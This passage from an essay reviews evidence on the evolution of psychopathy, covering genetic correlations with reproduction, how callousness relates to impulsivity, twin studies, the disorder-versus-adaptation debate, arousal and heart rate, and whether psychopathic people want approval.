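Surveys cannot show whether people who have more children also pass on genes for psychopathy. Geneticists can approach this question with a genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genetic variants influence two traits. The correlation runs from −1 to 1.

In *Exploring the genetic correlations of antisocial behaviour and life history traits*, Tielbeek, Barnes and colleagues (2018) combined data on antisocial behaviour from 31,968 people and compared them with large genetic studies of reproduction. Genetic variants linked to antisocial behaviour tended also to be linked to having a first child earlier (a genetic correlation of −0.64 with age at first birth) and having more children (0.50).

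This genetic evidence tests the evolutionary theories more directly than most survey evidence does, but the estimates are uncertain. The variants accounted for only 2.9% of the differences in antisocial behaviour, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so there was little genetic signal. The researchers called the results preliminary and expected larger studies to find weaker correlations. They also found no genetic correlation between antisocial behaviour and age at first menstruation, although a fast life history should include early puberty.

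A larger study confirmed the link with early parenthood. In *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (2022), Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues analysed data from 85,359 people and checked their results in another 8,058. Antisocial behaviour had genetic correlations of −0.58 with age at first birth, −0.54 with the father's age at death and −0.46 with years of schooling.

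The fast life-history account predicts the observed combination of early parenthood and shorter lives. But education offers another explanation, because people who leave school early often have children early. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* found that education had a genetic correlation of 0.81 with age at first birth and −0.35 with number of children. Antisocial behaviour has a genetic correlation of −0.46 with education. If education were the only connection, antisocial behaviour would therefore have a genetic correlation of −0.46 × 0.81 = −0.37 with age at first birth, nearly two-thirds of the observed −0.58. For number of children, the figure would be −0.46 × −0.35 = 0.16, about a third of the 0.50 in the earlier study.

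Poor self-control is a likely cause of both early school-leaving and early parenthood. *A polygenic score for age-at-first-birth predicts disinhibition* linked weak restraint to a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on the timing of parenthood. According to its introduction, early pregnancy often results from risky sexual behaviour. In *Genetic association study of childhood aggression across raters, instruments, and age*, age at first birth had one of the largest negative genetic correlations with aggression, meaning that variants associated with earlier parenthood also tend to be associated with more aggression.

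These studies measured aggression, rule-breaking and poor restraint, which belong mostly to Factor 2, and none measured callousness separately. Rash people may have children early whether or not they are callous, which would produce much the same genetic correlations. Međedović says in PsyPost's *Psychopathy associated with complex reproductive success trade offs and harsh childhood environments* that researchers still need genetic correlations between psychopathy itself and fitness "to be absolutely sure" that it is evolving.

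### Equal fitness is hard to detect

If frequency-dependent selection keeps psychopathy at a stable level, people high in psychopathic traits should leave as many descendants as everyone else, so finding that they have more children would not confirm the theory. The raw Croatian correlation of −0.01 fits the prediction of equal numbers better than the adjusted coefficient does.

We would also expect this result if psychopathy had no effect on fitness, or an effect too small for the survey to detect. A small effect could still matter over evolutionary time. If a type that passed intact from parent to child left 5% fewer descendants each generation, it would shrink to about an eighth of its starting size relative to other people in forty generations, or roughly a thousand years. The Croatian survey had 690 participants. Given the average and spread of family sizes in that sample, researchers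 would need about 4,400 psychopathic people and 4,400 others to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference.

A more direct test would check whether psychopathic people have more descendants where they are rare, but none of the studies reviewed here did this. Međedović and Hromatko found no difference between cities and villages in how psychopathy related to family size, but the size of a settlement does not show how common cheaters are there.

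Low fertility would not refute every version of the theory either, because Mealey's account of secondary sociopaths requires only that they have more children than they would have had by living honestly.

### The missing comparison

The joint-selection hypothesis predicts, more specifically, that people who are both callous and impulsive have more surviving children than the separate effects of the two traits would suggest. To test this, researchers have to measure the traits separately and compare four groups. The numbers of surviving children below are invented.

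| | Not impulsive | Impulsive |
|---|---|---|
| Not callous | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Callous | 1.8 | 2.0 |

People who are callous but not impulsive have 0.2 fewer children here than people with neither trait, and people who are impulsive but not callous have 0.3 fewer. If the effects added up, people with both traits would have 1.5 children. They have 2.0, as many as people with neither, so each trait goes with fewer children only when the other is absent.

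Researchers who studied one trait at a time would miss this. Suppose 20% of people are callous, 20% are impulsive, and the traits occur independently. Impulsive people would then average 1.76 children, compared with 1.96 for everyone else, because most impulsive people are not callous. Callous people would average 1.84, compared with 1.94 for non-callous people. The researchers would report that both traits reduce fertility, even though each increases fertility among people who have the other.

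The findings on separate facets cannot rule out joint selection, but they offer little support for it. If the effects of the traits simply add up, the most successful exploiter would be manipulative but restrained. Total psychopathy scores are no better for testing joint selection, since someone with moderate levels of both traits can get the same total as someone who is very callous but careful.

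None of the studies reviewed here tested whether callousness and impulsivity interact to affect how many children or grandchildren people have. Međedović and Hromatko tested whether the effect of psychopathy depended on sex or size of settlement, and the study of convicts tested whether it depended on family background. The simulation by Testori and colleagues comes closer but did not separate selfishness from risk-taking.

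Large surveys that already record family size could fill this gap by measuring the two traits separately. The most useful participants would be past childbearing age and have adult children, so that researchers could also count grandchildren.

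## Do callousness and impulsivity separate in people?

That four-group comparison requires people who are callous but not impulsive. If the two traits are strongly correlated, such people will be hard to find.

### How often the traits go together

Researchers usually measure the link between callousness and impulsivity by the correlation between the two PCL-R factors. *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality* reports a correlation of 0.46 in a representative sample of Spanish prisoners. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* cites correlations between 0.39 and 0.54 from other large samples.

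Each factor mixes several traits, so the separate facets address the question more directly. Among the Spanish prisoners, the emotional facet, which includes callousness, correlated at only 0.36 with the lifestyle facet, which includes impulsiveness. The facet for charm and manipulation correlated slightly more strongly with the lifestyle facet, at 0.46.

Results from the questionnaire for Patrick's three traits are similar. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* uses correlations from Sharpe and colleagues of 0.49 between meanness and disinhibition and −0.02 between boldness and disinhibition. A smaller study, *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning*, found a correlation of 0.62 between meanness and disinhibition. Correlations between these two scales may be inflated because their content overlaps, since the meanness scale includes excitement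 seeking and the disinhibition scale includes hostility.

Even with a correlation of 0.5, many people score high on one trait but not the other. The percentages in the table assume that both traits follow a bell curve. They are rough because real scores bunch towards the low end.

| Of the most callous fifth of people, the share who are | Traits unrelated | Correlation of 0.36 | Correlation of 0.5 |
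|---|---|---|---|
| in the most impulsive fifth | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| less impulsive than average | 50% | 30% | 22% |
| in the least impulsive fifth | 20% | 8% | 4% |

Highly callous people are roughly two to three times as likely as others to be highly impulsive, but most of them are not. Careless answers and badly worded questions weaken measured correlations, so the true link is probably somewhat stronger than the measured one. Correcting for the reliability of the scales in the smaller study raises the correlation from 0.49 to about 0.57, and the share of highly callous people who are also highly impulsive from 44% to about 48%.

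### A diagnosis built from both traits

The people clinicians classify as psychopaths are regularly both callous and impulsive, which may be partly a result of how they are selected. A score of 30 on the PCL-R requires at least ten points from Factor 2, which includes impulsivity. An invented example shows how much a cutoff like this can affect how often the two traits occur together in the selected group.

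Suppose callousness and impulsivity were unrelated, and a psychologist added the two scores together and diagnosed the top 1% as psychopaths. Those people would average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, higher than about 97% of the population. Anyone who met them would conclude that callous people are very impulsive.

If the traits correlated at 0.5 instead, the diagnosed group would average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on each. The correlation would make the group more impulsive, but most of its impulsivity would be there without it. To find out how impulsive callous people are, a psychologist should select the top 1% on callousness alone. This group's average impulsivity would be 1.3 standard deviations above the mean if the correlation were 0.5, and at the mean if it were zero.

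Studying only diagnosed people has the opposite effect and lowers the correlation between the two factors. A person who reaches the cut-off with a modest score on one factor must have a high score on the other, so higher scores on one tend to accompany lower scores on the other. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation among people in the top tenth on the total would be −0.33. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* found a correlation of only 0.27 among its psychopathic participants, too weak to be statistically reliable in a group that size, and noted that their scores covered a narrower range than those in larger studies.

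Comparing psychopaths with other people therefore exaggerates how closely callousness and impulsivity go together, while studying only psychopaths hides the link. That is a reason to prefer samples that researchers did not choose by psychopathy score, such as the Spanish prisoners, although courts also tend to select for both traits.

### Do the two traits predict different things?

Two traits can correlate at 0.5 and still be hard to tell apart in practice. *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network* (Sleep, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) pooled the research on Patrick's three traits and found that meanness and disinhibition were related to much the same things, including antisocial behaviour. If the two shared all their causes and consequences, it would make little sense to call them separate.

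But antisocial behaviour is a poor test. A man may hit someone because he doesn't care about the injury or because he can't restrain himself, and his criminal record will look the same. Empathy separates the traits better. In *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners*, men who scored high on meanness reported much less empathy. Men who scored high on disinhibition reported slightly more empathy than others, though the difference was not statistically significant. They were also more prone to anxiety and low mood. Other studies have disagreed about how disinhibition relates to empathy.

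The Swedish researchers suspected that their disinhibition scale partly measured attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). People with ADHD are impulsive and get into trouble more often than others. But according to research the study cites, they are not especially likely to become callous or manipulative, so impulsivity without callousness is common.

### Shared genes and separate genes

Twin studies can show why callousness and impulsivity are correlated. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers test whether one twin's callousness predicts the other's impulsivity better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. If it does, some of the same genes influence both traits.

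Call the contribution of genes to the correlation *a*, that of the home the twins share *c*, and that of experiences they don't share *e*. In the standard model, the correlations between callousness and impulsivity are then

within one person: *a* + *c* + *e*

between identical twins: *a* + *c*

between fraternal twins: *a*/2 + *c*

*Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* found a correlation of 0.54 between callousness and impulsivity, and attributed 39% of it (0.21) to genes. Shared environment accounts for another 0.24 and non-shared environment for 0.09. One twin's callousness should therefore correlate with the other's impulsivity at about 0.45 in identical pairs and 0.34 in fraternal ones. *Genetic and environmental influences on disinhibition, boldness, and meanness* (2018) analysed meanness and disinhibition in the same way in 1,016 Californian twins aged 19 and 20.

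| Age of twins | Share of the correlation due to genes | Due to the shared home | Due to experiences twins don't share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| 19–20 | 26% | 39% | 35% |

In both studies, genes explain less than half of the association between callousness and impulsivity. Each trait can still be strongly heritable, because the two may depend mostly on different genes. In an earlier study of nine- and ten-year-olds, genes accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the variation in both the emotional and interpersonal traits and the impulsive and antisocial ones.

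Suppose that meanness and disinhibition correlate at 0.5 in the young adults and that genes account for 40% of the variation in each. If exactly the same genes influenced both traits, they would contribute 0.40 to the correlation. Genes actually account for 26% of the correlation, which here would be 0.13. The genetic correlation between the traits would then be about a third (0.13 / 0.40), so most of the genetic influence on one would be separate from that on the other.

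Larsson, Andershed and Lichtenstein found more genetic overlap between the traits in a questionnaire study of 1,090 pairs of twins aged 16 and 17. A general psychopathic tendency, which was strongly influenced by genes, underlay callousness, impulsivity and manipulativeness. Callousness and impulsivity each had further genetic influences of their own, but the researchers detected none specific to manipulativeness. The size of the overlap is therefore uncertain, but these results suggest that callousness and impulsivity share some genetic influences and not others.

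The figures for the shared home need more caution. If the shared home accounted for 39% of a correlation of 0.5, it would contribute about 0.2, twice the maximum of 0.10 implied by Del Giudice's estimate for adults. Most twin studies of psychopathy in teenagers and adults have also found that the shared home matters little.

The Californian study's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. When the researchers analysed the traits one at a time, they found that the shared home affected meanness but found no effect on disinhibition. If the home has no effect on disinhibition, it can't make the same children both mean and disinhibited. It probably had an effect too small to detect separately, in which case the 39% is a rough estimate.

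A shared home might matter through harsh parenting, which is a cue to danger in the fast life-history account. *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences* used reports from 1,842 adult twins on their upbringing and present personalities. Those who remembered worse parenting scored higher on manipulation, erratic lifestyle and antisocial tendencies, but not on callousness. The link came from experiences that twins did not share, so within a pair, the twin who remembered worse treatment tended to be more erratic.

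Memories of childhood are unreliable, and difficult children provoke harsher treatment. Still, if a bad childhood triggered callousness and impulsivity together, callousness should have shown the same link to a bad childhood that impulsivity did.

### The callous planner

People who care little for others but plan well ahead would show that callousness and impulsivity can separate. Machiavellians seem to be a better candidate than people high in McDonald's fearless dominance, which need not involve callousness. Machiavellians are usually described as emotionally cold and contemptuous of others, and as manipulating people strategically instead of on impulse.

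The older Machiavellianism questionnaires barely measure planning. The most common one, the Mach-IV, gives a single overall score, so a bitter and cynical person with no plans could score high on it. The short scale in many Dark Triad surveys includes the statement "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". Someone who agrees with it enjoys manipulating people but may not think far ahead. For this reason, some psychologists argue that Machiavellianism scales measure much the same thing as psychopathy scales.

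A German survey of 869 adults gives their criticism some support. In *Fast, but not so Furious*, Horsten, Hilbig and colleagues (2022) compared a dozen unpleasant traits with scores on the Mini-K, on which high scores indicate a slow life history. Machiavellianism and psychopathy had almost the same correlation with the Mini-K, at −0.26 and −0.27. One of the Mini-K's six parts covers insight, planning and control, so if the Machiavellianism scale picked out planners, they should have scored higher on the Mini-K than psychopathic people.

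The other five parts of the Mini-K weaken this evidence, though. Four concern parents, friends, family and community, and the fifth concerns avoiding harm. A cold, careful embezzler with no friends could therefore score as having a fast life-history strategy while planning better than anyone else in the sample.

Newer questionnaires divide Machiavellianism into agency (drive and assertiveness), antagonism and planfulness. Mahadevan and Jordan (2025), in *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, compare these with boldness, meanness and disinhibition, the three traits in Patrick's model of psychopathy. In this scheme, antagonism identifies Machiavellians and psychopaths equally well, but only Machiavellians plan.

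A scale that adds planfulness to antagonism describes callous planners well, but it cannot show how common they are. It will give them its highest scores however rare they are, just as the PCL-R gives its highest scores to callous people who act rashly. The relevant evidence is how the traits correlate with one another before they are combined into a total score.

Across two surveys with 591 participants, Mahadevan and Jordan found that people high in the Dark Triad traits generally wanted respect and admiration, but did not much want others to like and accept them. In the second survey, which measured the parts of these traits separately, this pattern was associated mainly with the assertive and antagonistic parts and not with those concerning planning or impulsivity.

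The result bears on a view that Mahadevan and Jordan describe, in which all the dark traits belong to one coordinated system that serves the same social goals. Impulsivity doesn't appear to belong to such a system, but it could still have helped callous ancestors, whatever they consciously wanted.

Behaviour in experiments, such as the selective defection that Gervais and colleagues found, is better evidence of callous planning than either kind of questionnaire.

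### Is short-term thinking what unpleasant traits have in common?

Some evolutionary psychologists claim that a fast life history underlies unpleasant traits in general. Horsten and colleagues object that short-term thinking is neither sufficient nor necessary for treating others badly. Someone who buys chocolate on impulse, for example, harms nobody. Sadism is a liking for other people's suffering and has no particular time horizon, and Machiavellian scheming partly conflicts with short-term thinking.

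In their account, these traits share a readiness to pursue one's own advantage regardless of the harm to others, or even because of it, along with beliefs that justify doing so. Someone with that readiness could want money tonight or a company in twenty years.

Their data broadly agree. The unpleasant traits overlapped heavily, with a typical pair sharing 34% of their variation, but their common core shared only 8–9% of its variation with the Mini-K. Entitlement correlated with the Mini-K at −0.13 and narcissism at 0.06.

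One result suggests that callousness and a fast strategy do go together. The strongest correlation with the Mini-K, −0.46, was for brutal amoralism, one of the survey's closest scales to callousness, which includes agreement that other people's feelings don't matter as long as one is having fun. The Mini-K's questions about family and friends may account for much of this correlation, since people who care about nobody will tend to report poor relationships. The survey therefore gives good reason to doubt that everyone who harms others follows a fast strategy, but it can't show that callous people in particular have ordinary foresight.

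Delay discounting would be a more direct test, but nobody has clearly shown whether callous people still discount steeply once disinhibition is held constant. *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* found modest associations between steeper discounting and all four facets, but the facets overlap, so these results don't show whether callousness is related to discounting independently of the others. If callousness correlated with discounting at 0.15, disinhibition correlated with discounting at 0.20, and the two traits correlated at 0.5, holding disinhibition constant would leave callousness with a coefficient of (0.15 − 0.5 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.5²), or about 0.07. An effect that small would be easy to miss and would make little difference to anyone's life. More of the effect would remain if disinhibition were less closely related to discounting.

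### What a partial separation allows

People can evidently be callous and still have at least ordinary self-restraint, so callousness does not always bring short-termism with it. At a correlation of 0.5 between callousness and impulsivity, more than 20% of people in the most callous fifth are less impulsive than average. About 0.8% of the population are in both the most callous fifth and the least impulsive fifth, which is close to the usual estimate of how common psychopathy is.

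Most people who are callous but less impulsive than average are callous only by comparison with their neighbours, and may be devoted to a wife or a son. The combination becomes rarer as callousness increases. If the same correlation holds at the extreme, only about 4% of people three standard deviations above the mean in callousness are less impulsive than average. Someone who cared about nobody would be even more extreme, and surveys include almost no one like that. A total absence of concern might also affect foresight in ways that a partial absence does not.

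The existence of people with one trait but not the other also doesn't explain why the two are correlated. Smoking and heavy drinking go together too, but counting the smokers who don't drink wouldn't show whether one habit encourages the other or the same people are prone to both. Callousness and impulsivity could correlate because selection favoured the combination, because some genes happen to affect both, or because the same misfortunes damage both concern for others and self-control.

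## Is the pairing a design, a side effect or a disorder?

If selection favoured callousness and impulsivity as a pair, people with both traits should have developed normally, even if they cause a lot of trouble. If harmful genes or early injuries produce the pair, these people should tend to show other signs of damage. If some bodily peculiarity, such as an underactive stress response, happens to make people both callous and impulsive, it should account for much of the correlation between the two traits.

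These possibilities overlap, because an underactive stress response could itself be an adaptation or a fault.

### What would make psychopathy a disorder?

Most writers on this question use the American scholar Jerome Wakefield's definition of a mental disorder as a "harmful dysfunction". The condition must cause "some harm or deprivation of benefit to the person" by the standards of that person's culture, as *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach* quotes him. The harm must also come from an internal mechanism that fails to do what it evolved to do. Grief is therefore not a disorder, although it hurts, if healthy minds grieve after a loss, and neither is a fault that harms nobody.

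Writers disagree about whether a disorder must harm the person who has it. The test in *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* requires this, so a swindler who enjoys his life would not have a disorder, however many people he ruins. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, also count harm to others. Many diagnosed psychopaths meet both versions of the harm requirement, since they spend years in prison, and the argument is mostly about dysfunction.

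Krupp and colleagues argue that researchers often mistake difference for dysfunction. Psychopathic people behave differently, so their brains must differ somehow, but the brains of English and French speakers must also differ without either being disordered. Even the loss of an important capacity can be an adaptation. A sterile worker ant, for example, spreads her genes by raising close relatives who share them. Selection might likewise have reduced guilt in some people.

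Leedom and Hartoonian Almas argue that psychopathy is a dysfunction in *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?*, a commentary on the group's earlier study of violence against relatives. They cite a theory that psychopathic people process other people's fear and distress poorly. These signals normally restrain aggression, so on this view that restraint fails in psychopathic people.

But the brake would be just as weak if selection had removed it because exploiters did better without one. Studying the brake alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers also need to look for damage elsewhere.

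### Could mutations keep a harmful trait going?

The disorder view has trouble explaining why personality disorders are so common, according to Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro's *The evolution of personality disorders* (2023). These disorders are up to 45% heritable, and 9–12% of people have one. If they reduced fitness, selection should have made them rarer.

A steady supply of new mutations, the rival to Mealey's account raised earlier, could solve it. Suppose a share *p* of people have a harmful condition, they leave a fraction *s* fewer children than others, and mutation creates new cases in a share *u* of births. The condition stays at a steady level when mutation adds as many cases as selection removes:

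*u* = *p* × *s*

If 1% of people are affected and they leave 10% fewer children, *u* is 0.001, or one new mutation per thousand births. If a harmful mutation in any given gene occurs in one birth in 100,000, a hundred such genes would supply enough mutations. The example unrealistically assumes that a single mutation can cause the whole condition, but it shows that the supply of mutations could be large enough.

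A mutation that disturbed brain growth could weaken both concern for others and self-control, which would explain why they fail together. Such a mutation would probably affect other abilities too. *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (Pullman, Refaie and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis that checked for this. Psychopathy and signs of disturbed development, such as low IQ, were each associated with criminal behaviour, but not with each other.

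### Birth complications, asymmetry and left-handedness

In 2001, Martin Lalumière and colleagues looked for other signs of disturbed development in offenders. According to Pullman and colleagues' summary, offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer complications around birth, such as infection or fetal distress. They also had less fluctuating asymmetry, the small random differences between the left and right sides of the body that tend to increase when something disrupts growth. Non-psychopathic offenders were less symmetrical than non-offenders, while psychopathic offenders were no different from non-offenders.

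This is evidence against a generally rough start in life, but a fault in one small brain circuit need not make anyone's ears uneven.

Handedness offers another indirect check. Most left-handers are healthy, but a group whose brains developed under strain should contain more of them than the general population, where the rate is about 10.6%. Genes and shared homes explain little of the variation in handedness, so most of it seems to come from chance events in early development. Left-handedness and mixed-handedness are also more common after low birth weight, birth complications and stress in pregnancy. People with schizophrenia, for example, have 1.55 times the usual odds of not being right-handed, which would raise a rate of 10.6% to about 15.5%.

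Pullman and colleagues pooled 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people. The adaptation and disorder views make different predictions in different settings, because many non-psychopathic offenders also have mental illnesses or developmental problems. If psychopathic offenders are healthy, they should be right-handed more often than other offenders.

| Comparison | People | Adaptation view predicts | Disorder view predicts | Difference found (95% interval) |
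|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and low scorers in the community | 757 | No difference | More non-right-handers | 0.01 (−0.24 to 0.26) |
| Psychopathic and other offenders | 966 | Fewer non-right-handers | No difference | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) |
| Psychopathic and other psychiatric patients | 95 | No difference | More non-right-handers | −0.10 (−0.80 to 0.61) |

The differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means psychopathic people were less often right-handed. On the same scale, the difference for schizophrenia is 0.24.

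None of the three differences is statistically significant. Pullman and colleagues conclude that the disorder view received no support, which seems a little strong. The community interval includes 0.24, so psychopathic people could be as far from the usual rate as people with schizophrenia. The disorder view also predicted the lack of a difference among offenders. Pullman and colleagues acknowledge that this result counts against the adaptation view if the other offenders had mental disorders, but most of the original studies did not record enough information to tell whether they did.

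They also looked at the two factors of psychopathy separately in offenders. Those who scored high on Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial half, tended to be right-handed less often (0.16). Those who scored high on Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional half, tended to be right-handed more often (−0.27). Both intervals just include zero. The Factor 1 estimate also leaves out, as an outlier, a study that supplied 420 of the 626 participants. Including it changes the estimate to 0.10, in the opposite direction.

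If the contrast did hold up, it would count against joint selection, because it would suggest that callousness and manipulativeness occur in people who developed normally, while impulsivity is partly a sign of disturbed development. Callousness might then be an adaptation, but its pairing with impulsivity would not be.

Lalumière and Krupp both worked on the handedness study and have argued for the adaptation view, so an independent group should repeat the work, preferably by comparing psychopathic offenders with other offenders after excluding anyone with another mental illness.

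### Does low arousal cause both traits?

Mealey traced both thrill-seeking and a lack of conscience to an underactive nervous system. Zijlmans, Marhe and colleagues (2021), in *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression*, distinguish two versions of this idea. In low arousal theory, people misbehave for stimulation, while in fearlessness theory they misbehave because they don't fear the consequences.

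Steven Byrnes argues that sociopaths are often lazy and impulsive because chronically low arousal leads to boredom and thrill-seeking. He was replying to a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, his essay about human motives and AI. A reader had suggested that these failings might show that social rewards make minds more capable. Byrnes concluded that the human case doesn't support a lesson about minds in general.

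Byrnes also hypothesizes that arousal amplifies our reactions to other people's feelings but not hunger or most other appetites. An under-aroused person would therefore feel little sympathy or shame but want food and comfort as much as anyone. Callousness and restlessness would then both be effects of low arousal.

He doubts that selection maintained sociopaths as rare cheaters. He argues that people in a small group would learn the character of someone they had lived with for years. Sociopathy is also about as common as schizophrenia and profound autism, which he thinks were very unlikely to have been useful to hunter-gatherers. He prefers the idea that frequency-dependent selection keeps many aspects of personality varied, and that a child occasionally ends up with a harmful combination of extremes.

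The comparison with schizophrenia is weak evidence, since harmful and useful traits can be equally common. But the rest of the proposal doesn't require a special strategy. If one person in ten is unusually callous, one in ten is unusually impulsive and the traits are unrelated, one person in a hundred will be both. On this view, people with moderate levels of each trait should do as well as anyone else, and those at the extremes should do worse. Pullman and colleagues also expect the most extreme psychopaths to do badly, so the two sides disagree mainly about people with less extreme scores.

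### Resting heart rate

The evidence linking a low resting heart rate to crime is much better than the evidence linking it to callousness. *Low autonomic arousal as a risk factor for reoffending* covered 407,533 convicted Swedish men whose pulse the army had measured when they were 18. Men with a resting heart rate of 60 or below reoffended at a 17% higher rate than men at 82 or above, and their rate of violent reoffending was 23% higher. In *Lower autonomic arousal as a risk factor for criminal offending*, female conscripts with the slowest pulses had a 35% higher rate of conviction than those with the fastest. *Low resting heart rate is associated with violence in late adolescence* (Murray, Hallal and colleagues, 2016) linked a slow pulse to violence among 3,618 young people in Brazil.

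*Cardiac Autonomic Function and Psychological Characteristics of Heterosexual Female Perpetrators* summarises another Swedish study, which followed more than 700,000 men for 35 years. Men with slower pulses committed more crimes of most kinds and also had more accidental injuries. The injuries, which a lack of sympathy wouldn't explain, suggest that a slow pulse goes with recklessness. Recklessness could also account for much of the crime.

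Findings on psychopathy itself conflict. *Born this way?* describes Michael Lorber's meta-analysis of 95 studies, which linked psychopathy to low skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal, but found no clear effect for heart rate. *Heart rate and skin conductance associations with physical aggression* (2022) pooled 769 results from 101 studies of antisocial people and found effects in both directions. The largest were for psychopathy and for the most violent offenders.

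Zijlmans and colleagues measured heart rate, breathing-related changes in heart rate, skin conductance and the timing of heartbeats in 112 young Dutch men with many problems, most of whom had criminal records. None was reliably related to the men's psychopathic traits and aggression, and the results favoured a model with no link by about ten to one or more. Callousness was almost unrelated to resting heart rate, and impulsive men, if anything, had higher heart rates.

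The men also watched two film clips of crying boys. Their physical reactions did not differ reliably with how callous they were, which is mild evidence against the theory that psychopathic people have a faulty response to distress. But the clips changed the average pulse by only two or three beats a minute, so a small difference would have been hard to detect.

A larger Dutch study found the reverse of what low arousal theory predicts. Blankenstein, de Rooij and colleagues (2021), in *Neurobiological correlates of antisociality across adolescence and young adulthood*, combined six samples totalling 1,489 people aged 9 to 27. People with more callous and manipulative traits tended to have a shorter pause between the electrical signal for a heartbeat and the opening of the heart's valve. A shorter pause indicates more activity in the part of the nervous system that prepares the body to fight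 or flee.

If low arousal were the only thing connecting callousness and impulsivity, the correlation between the two traits would equal the product of each trait's correlation with low arousal. A correlation of 0.4 between them would therefore require each to correlate with low arousal at about 0.63.

The difference in heart rate that Mealey cited, 0.84 standard deviations, corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.39. If callousness and impulsivity each had that correlation with arousal, arousal would produce a correlation of 0.15 between them. Zijlmans and colleagues note that later studies have found smaller differences. If each trait's correlation with arousal were 0.1, the correlation between them would be only 0.01. Resting heart rate is a rough measure of arousal because fitness also affects it, so arousal's true contribution could be larger. But the differences measured so far are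 much too small to explain the pairing.

### Learning from punishment

Low arousal should have a clearer effect on learning from punishment. A child who barely feels a scolding has less reason to avoid the next one, even if she remembers it well. Byrnes draws a comparison with people who cannot feel pain. They are often careless with their bodies although they know that injuries will cause them problems later, so knowing about a consequence does not always replace feeling it.

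Researchers could test the low-arousal explanation with a game in which some responses win money and others lose it. A psychopathic player might repeat a losing response because losing does not upset him, because he is too intent on winning to notice, or because he cannot stop once he has started. Only the first reason fits low arousal. To tell the three apart, researchers could measure his bodily reaction to each loss and make him pause before the next turn. If he stopped repeating losing responses when forced to pause, the cause was probably poor restraint rather than a lack of fear.

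The children in Noba's chapter who learned slowly from punishment had both callous traits and conduct problems, so the finding does not show which of the two is linked to slow learning. *Skin Conductance Responses to a Discrete Threat in Virtual Reality* describes the idea that children with psychopathic traits lack fear and so worry little about punishment or injury. It calls the relationship between fear and psychopathic traits somewhat unresolved, partly because researchers define fear differently and get inconsistent results for different traits.

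Even a clear result would cover only part of short-termism, because it would not explain a failure to work towards distant rewards.

### Do people stick to plans because others approve?

A lack of social motives might explain that failure. Byrnes uses the term Approval Reward for an innate reward that people get when others approve of them, or when they imagine that approval. In *6 reasons*, he argues that this reward keeps most people working towards distant goals.

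One of Byrnes's examples is an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. She has never been a doctor, so she can't have learned from experience that being a doctor is rewarding. Something has to make the class attractive now, and he thinks it is almost always approval. Another example is someone saving for a car. Saving is partly unpleasant, but the saver feels proud of the plan and tells friends about it, or imagines telling them, so some of the reward arrives immediately.

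The discounting formula from the first section shows how much a small immediate reward can matter. Suppose being a doctor will be worth 100 to the student in 15 years. She needs this class to become one, but it bores her, and avoiding the boredom is worth 10 to her now. If her discount rate *k* is 1 per year, the career is worth 100 / (1 + 15) = 6.25 to her now, so she skips the class. If going also brings approval worth 5, the total is 11.25 and she goes. A classmate with a *k* below 0.6 would go without any approval, because the career alone would be worth more than 10 to him now.

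A person who got no reward from approval might therefore abandon many plans that others finish. Lack of social feeling would then directly cause short-termism, at least in people who steeply discount future rewards.

Byrnes attributes sociopaths' impulsivity to low arousal and does not draw this conclusion about them, but his comment gives it some support. He argues that an ideal planner could get every benefit of approval by working out when to seek it. But people often fail to think of the right step or can't be bothered, so he thinks they do better if they want approval for its own sake. A callous man may therefore know that a good reputation would benefit him and still neglect it, because he gets no immediate reward for maintaining it.

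Yet in the same essay, Byrnes describes sociopaths as "in certain ways" somewhat more like calculating planners than other people are. Byrnes means an agent that chooses each step for its results and doesn't care how it looks. This seems to conflict with the idea that people without Approval Reward plan poorly.

A person can be both calculating and unreliable if calculation and persistence are different abilities. Suppose a man devises an insurance fraud that his friends would be too ashamed to consider. His lack of shame gives him more plans to choose from, but it doesn't help him keep false records every week for three years. He may give up after a month because the work is dull and he takes no pride in doing it well.

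This reconciliation has limits, because approval is not the only immediate reward a plan can offer. Byrnes points out that someone who enjoys a meal may go back to the restaurant a month later, after working out the bus timetable and a new walking route, all motivated by the food. If our fraudster loved money that much, he might keep perfect records because he enjoyed watching the balance grow. Wanting approval can also encourage recklessness, as when teenagers drive too fast to impress their friends, so a person who didn't want it would lack some bad motives as well as good ones.

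### Do psychopathic people want approval?

Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, asked 505 adults what they enjoy about other people. Those with more psychopathic traits enjoyed cruelty more (a correlation of 0.70) and kindness less (−0.45), but enjoyed admiration about as much as everyone else (0.05). The correlation with admiration was close to zero for both the emotional traits, which include callousness, and the impulsive ones (0.01 and 0.07).

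If enjoyment of approval linked callousness to impulsivity, people high in either trait should enjoy approval less. The figures for the two traits are 0.01 and 0.07, and multiplying them, as for arousal, gives practically zero.

A second study gave 110 men a reaction-time task in which they could win a pound symbol or Facebook's thumbs-up. Manipulative men responded faster for the thumbs-up relative to the pound symbol, and Foulkes and colleagues suggest that approval may be especially valuable to people who manipulate others. However, the symbols were worth nothing, and manipulativeness did not reliably predict speed for either symbol on its own.

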